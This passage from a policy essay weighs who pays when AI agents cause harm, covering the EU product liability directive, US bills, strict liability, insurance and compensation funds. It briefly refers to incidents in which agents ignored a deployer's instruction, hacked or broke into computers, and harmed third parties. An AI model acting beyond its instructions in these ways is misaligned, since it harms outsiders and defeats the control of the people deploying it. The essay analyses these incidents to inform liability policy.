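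The directive's rules would help few of the victims in the incidents of 2026. They compensate people, not companies or public bodies, and only for injury, damage to property, and loss of data they do not use for work. They would not cover the $500 lost on notebooks or the cost of Hugging Face's investigation. They would cover a false report to the police only if it caused a recognised psychological injury. The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so older agents remain under the old rules. Claimants may have to wait in any country that misses the deadline, because a directive generally does not bind private companies until national law puts it into effect.

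Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, have pointed to gaps in the law since the recent incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is enough for autonomous agents. The Act lets regulators question and fine companies, but fines do not compensate victims.

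### Lawsuits instead of rules in the United States

The Trump administration opposes most new AI rules and prefers to rely on lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on 9 October a White House task force also warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm", but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak for this purpose and that courts have set few precedents on who pays.

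Liability deters only if victims can win, and that depends on the questions that are still uncertain. If the administration wants lawsuits to replace rules, it needs Congress or the courts to settle those questions.

Hennis reports that on 25 September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, compared agents to tools and objected to describing them as actors that "break loose". He said that when companies had described systems as beyond human control, audit trails later showed that the systems were carrying out somebody's instructions. He also suggested that the FTC's powers over companies that hide data breaches might extend to AI developers.

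Ferguson's view usefully stops companies from blaming the machine, but it does not settle who pays when an agent chooses a harmful way to carry out a harmless instruction. In the building manager's case, the instruction was good and the agent ignored it. Ferguson's remarks are not a rule, and he told Congress in April that the FTC should not be an "all-purpose AI regulator" (Koenig (2026), in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). The FTC is also a limited source of compensation, because in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering money for victims.

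Several proposals in Congress would change who can sue:

- **The Hawley–Murphy bill.** Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would make both operators and developers civilly and criminally liable for hacking by agents. Senator Hawley described his plan as liability for "reckless" design and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Stanciuc describes the bill as covering developers who fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which would be easier to prove than recklessness.
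- **The CLAIM Act.** This draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports. Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.
- **A Senate negotiators' draft.** Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, it might displace AB 316.

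None of these is law. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on testing and liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026), but President Trump could veto them.

### Whether developers should pay without fault

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm its model caused even if it had been careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do either must compensate neighbours they harm, however careful they were, because these activities are unusual and remain dangerous even with precautions.

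Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution, and each of its 50,000 deployments still has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing $1 million of harm to a stranger. On average, that is five accidents and $5 million of harm a year. Under negligence law, the victims bear this whole loss because nobody was careless. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties. Under strict liability, the developer would have to compensate the victims, and could cover this by charging $100 more a year for each deployment. Customers who gain less than that from an agent would stop using it, which is desirable because those agents do more harm than good on average.

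An article in Lawfare adds that developers are usually best placed to prevent harm, because they choose the training data, the design and the safeguards. A victim would also no longer have to prove what careful AI development looks like. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that this is hard to prove while norms of safe practice are still emerging (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

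Calo nevertheless doubts that courts will impose strict liability under existing law if they regard AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also finds that AI mostly fits traditional tort law. According to a summary in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he sees distinctive problems only for complex systems and for systems that benefit third parties. The problem of third-party benefits is a real objection to strict liability. A company whose agent repairs security holes in free software helps millions of people who pay it nothing. If the company had to pay for every accident but could not charge for most of the benefits, it might stop making the repairs.

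The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that it is too early to rely on tort law while AI norms are so new, and that differing state rules would stifle innovation and burden small developers (Weil, 2025, in *The Case for AI Liability*). The first argument seems to apply more to negligence than to strict liability, because judges need settled norms to decide whether a developer was careful, and strict liability does not require that decision.

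A more practical objection is that deployers control a great deal. If the developer always paid, the building manager would have little reason to restrict the agent's access. A court could address this by letting the courier claim from the developer and the developer recover part of the money from a careless manager. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* instead proposes strict liability for whoever runs the model. This would encourage careful deployment and cover models that anyone can download, but an individual running one at home may have no money to pay a claim.

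The case for strict liability is strongest when an agent harms a stranger. Unlike business customers, the courier could not negotiate over price and risk or refuse to use the agent.

Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. The rules discussed above suggest several of these gaps. A developer's contracts limit what its customers can recover. In the US, a company that supplies a sound component usually isn't liable for a product that someone else built badly, and a developer can describe its model as such a component. If an incident happens during a test, there is not yet a product to call defective. If the agent being tested breaks into a computer, nobody may have had the intent that hacking law requires, and a negligence claim may also fail if the victim loses only money.

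Hugging Face would have a stronger negligence claim against OpenAI than most claimants in such cases. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it had nobody else to blame, and it has accepted that it could have responded sooner. But Hugging Face's losses were probably the cost of investigating and of replacing credentials, which a court might treat as purely financial.

### How insurance could change a deployer's choices

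Winning a case doesn't compensate the claimant if the defendant can't pay. In the earlier example, a deployer with $300,000 had no financial reason to spend $5,000 a year on a second approval step, even though the step would cut the annual chance of a $1 million loss from 2% to 1%. Compulsory insurance could change its decision. An insurer covering the whole $1 million would expect to pay out $20,000 a year without the step and $10,000 with it. It could therefore offer a discount of up to $10,000 for adding the step, and any discount above $5,000 would give the deployer a financial reason to do so.

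The insurance would have to be compulsory. An uninsured deployer can lose at most $300,000, so its expected loss is only $6,000 a year, and it would not choose to pay $20,000 for cover.

Insurance also depends on liability. If victims can rarely prove their claims, precautions save the insurer little, so the insurer has no reason to offer much of a discount for them. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue more generally in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance without liability will probably not make companies pay for the harm they cause.

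Many insurers have been trying to avoid covering these risks. Verisk, a company whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses for 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. In late 2025, W. R. Berkley, Great American and AIG asked US regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them. A business that has not checked its policy, and anyone its agent harms, may find that the policy does not cover the agent's mistakes.

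Some insurers sell specialist cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. Under such a policy, a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% might trigger a payment, but one that had always been 85% accurate would not. A single wrong answer like the one Moffatt received might not trigger a payment either.

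Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects 100 claims a year, costing $10 million, and more than 130 would be very unusual. If all the deployers use the same model and a fault in it hits every one of them about once a century, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer owes $1 billion in the year the fault occurs. It would have to hold far more capital or refuse to cover the risk, most easily through an exclusion. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI accepts that existing tort law deters very large harms poorly.

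### Certificates, deposits and shared funds

An insurer can require an agent to pass a test before covering it. In 2025 a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), announced a scheme of this kind, with a safety standard for agents, audits against the standard, and cover of up to $50 million. A certifier that pays claims with its own money can lose money by being lenient, a risk TRUSTe never faced when it issued privacy seals. But a firm that designs the standard and earns commission while another insurer pays the claims still has a reason to certify too many agents, so a buyer should ask how much of each claim the certifier pays.

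A deposit pays out faster than insurance because the money is already set aside. A marketplace could hold $5,000 from each deployer and use it to refund the notebook shopper within days. Someone would still have to decide whether the agent or the shopper made the mistake, because always favouring the shopper would invite false claims. Deposits suit frequent small losses, since a deposit large enough to cover the courier's injuries would exclude most small deployers.

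Being able to claim directly from an insurer would help people outside the organisation, as it does in Britain for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer first pays anyone a self-driving car injures, then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. If agents had similar cover, the courier would receive $200,000 without waiting for the manager and developer to settle their dispute. The European think tank interface suggests a separate part of Britain's approach to self-driving cars as a model for AI agents, because it moves liability from the person in the car to the makers.

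People harmed by an AI agent cannot claim compensation from its deployer if nobody can find the deployer. Jordi Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues, whose work Farrar describes, borrow from medieval English law on animals. They compare owned agents to dogs, whose owners pay for the damage, and a dangerous agent that nobody owns or controls to a wolf, for which there may be no one to hold liable. British motor insurers jointly fund a body that compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. Agent deployers could pay a small levy into a similar fund, although careful deployers would then be paying for careless ones.

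Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) sets out a comparable choice between ordinary liability, immunity for companies that submit to audits, and no-fault compensation. Immunity is the riskiest option for outsiders. If an audit misses a fault, the victim cannot sue the company, and audits can be poor when the audited company chooses the auditor, as happened with the Gujarat factories. A no-fault fund pays victims more reliably, but it deters carelessness only if careless companies contribute more.

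### What a score provider owes

Suppose a business accepts an order because a score provider rated the agent highly, and the agent turns out to be fraudulent. If the business subscribes to the scores, it can sue under its contract with the provider, subject to any limits the provider has included. If it only read a published score, it would have to claim negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did.

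US courts have long been reluctant to allow such claims by outsiders. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on accounts that an auditor had carelessly approved, and the court refused to hold the auditor liable for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability to an unlimited class of people. Many states now allow claims by members of a limited group whom the provider meant to guide. A provider would probably be open to such a claim if it sent a score to a particular marketplace for a particular kind of transaction, but might not be if it posted scores publicly.

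A credit rating agency can be liable to investors it has no contract with. Calling ratings opinions has often protected agencies in the US, but in 2014 an Australian appeal court held Standard & Poor's liable to local councils that had bought complex investments with its top rating. The investments soon lost most of their value. The councils had no contract with Standard & Poor's, but the agency knew that investors like them would rely on the rating, and no reasonable agency would have given it. The EU also lets investors sue rating agencies for gross negligence, but that rule does not cover scores for AI agents.

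The business would still have to prove that the provider produced the score carelessly, which could require evidence about hundreds of orders or access to the provider's methods. Even with that proof, a clear disclaimer might defeat the claim.

A deployer whose agent receives an unfairly low score has a different claim, for defamation. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit reporting agency wrongly told five subscribers that a building company had gone bankrupt. The US Supreme Court upheld an award of $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages. A false factual statement about an agent, such as a report of a fraud that never happened, might support a similar case, but a score of 0.4 is harder to prove false.

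If someone trusts an agent's score and the agent then harms other people, those people have the weakest claim because they never relied on the score. Under current law, the provider might have to compensate whoever relied on the score, but it would probably owe the others nothing, even if they suffered most of the loss.
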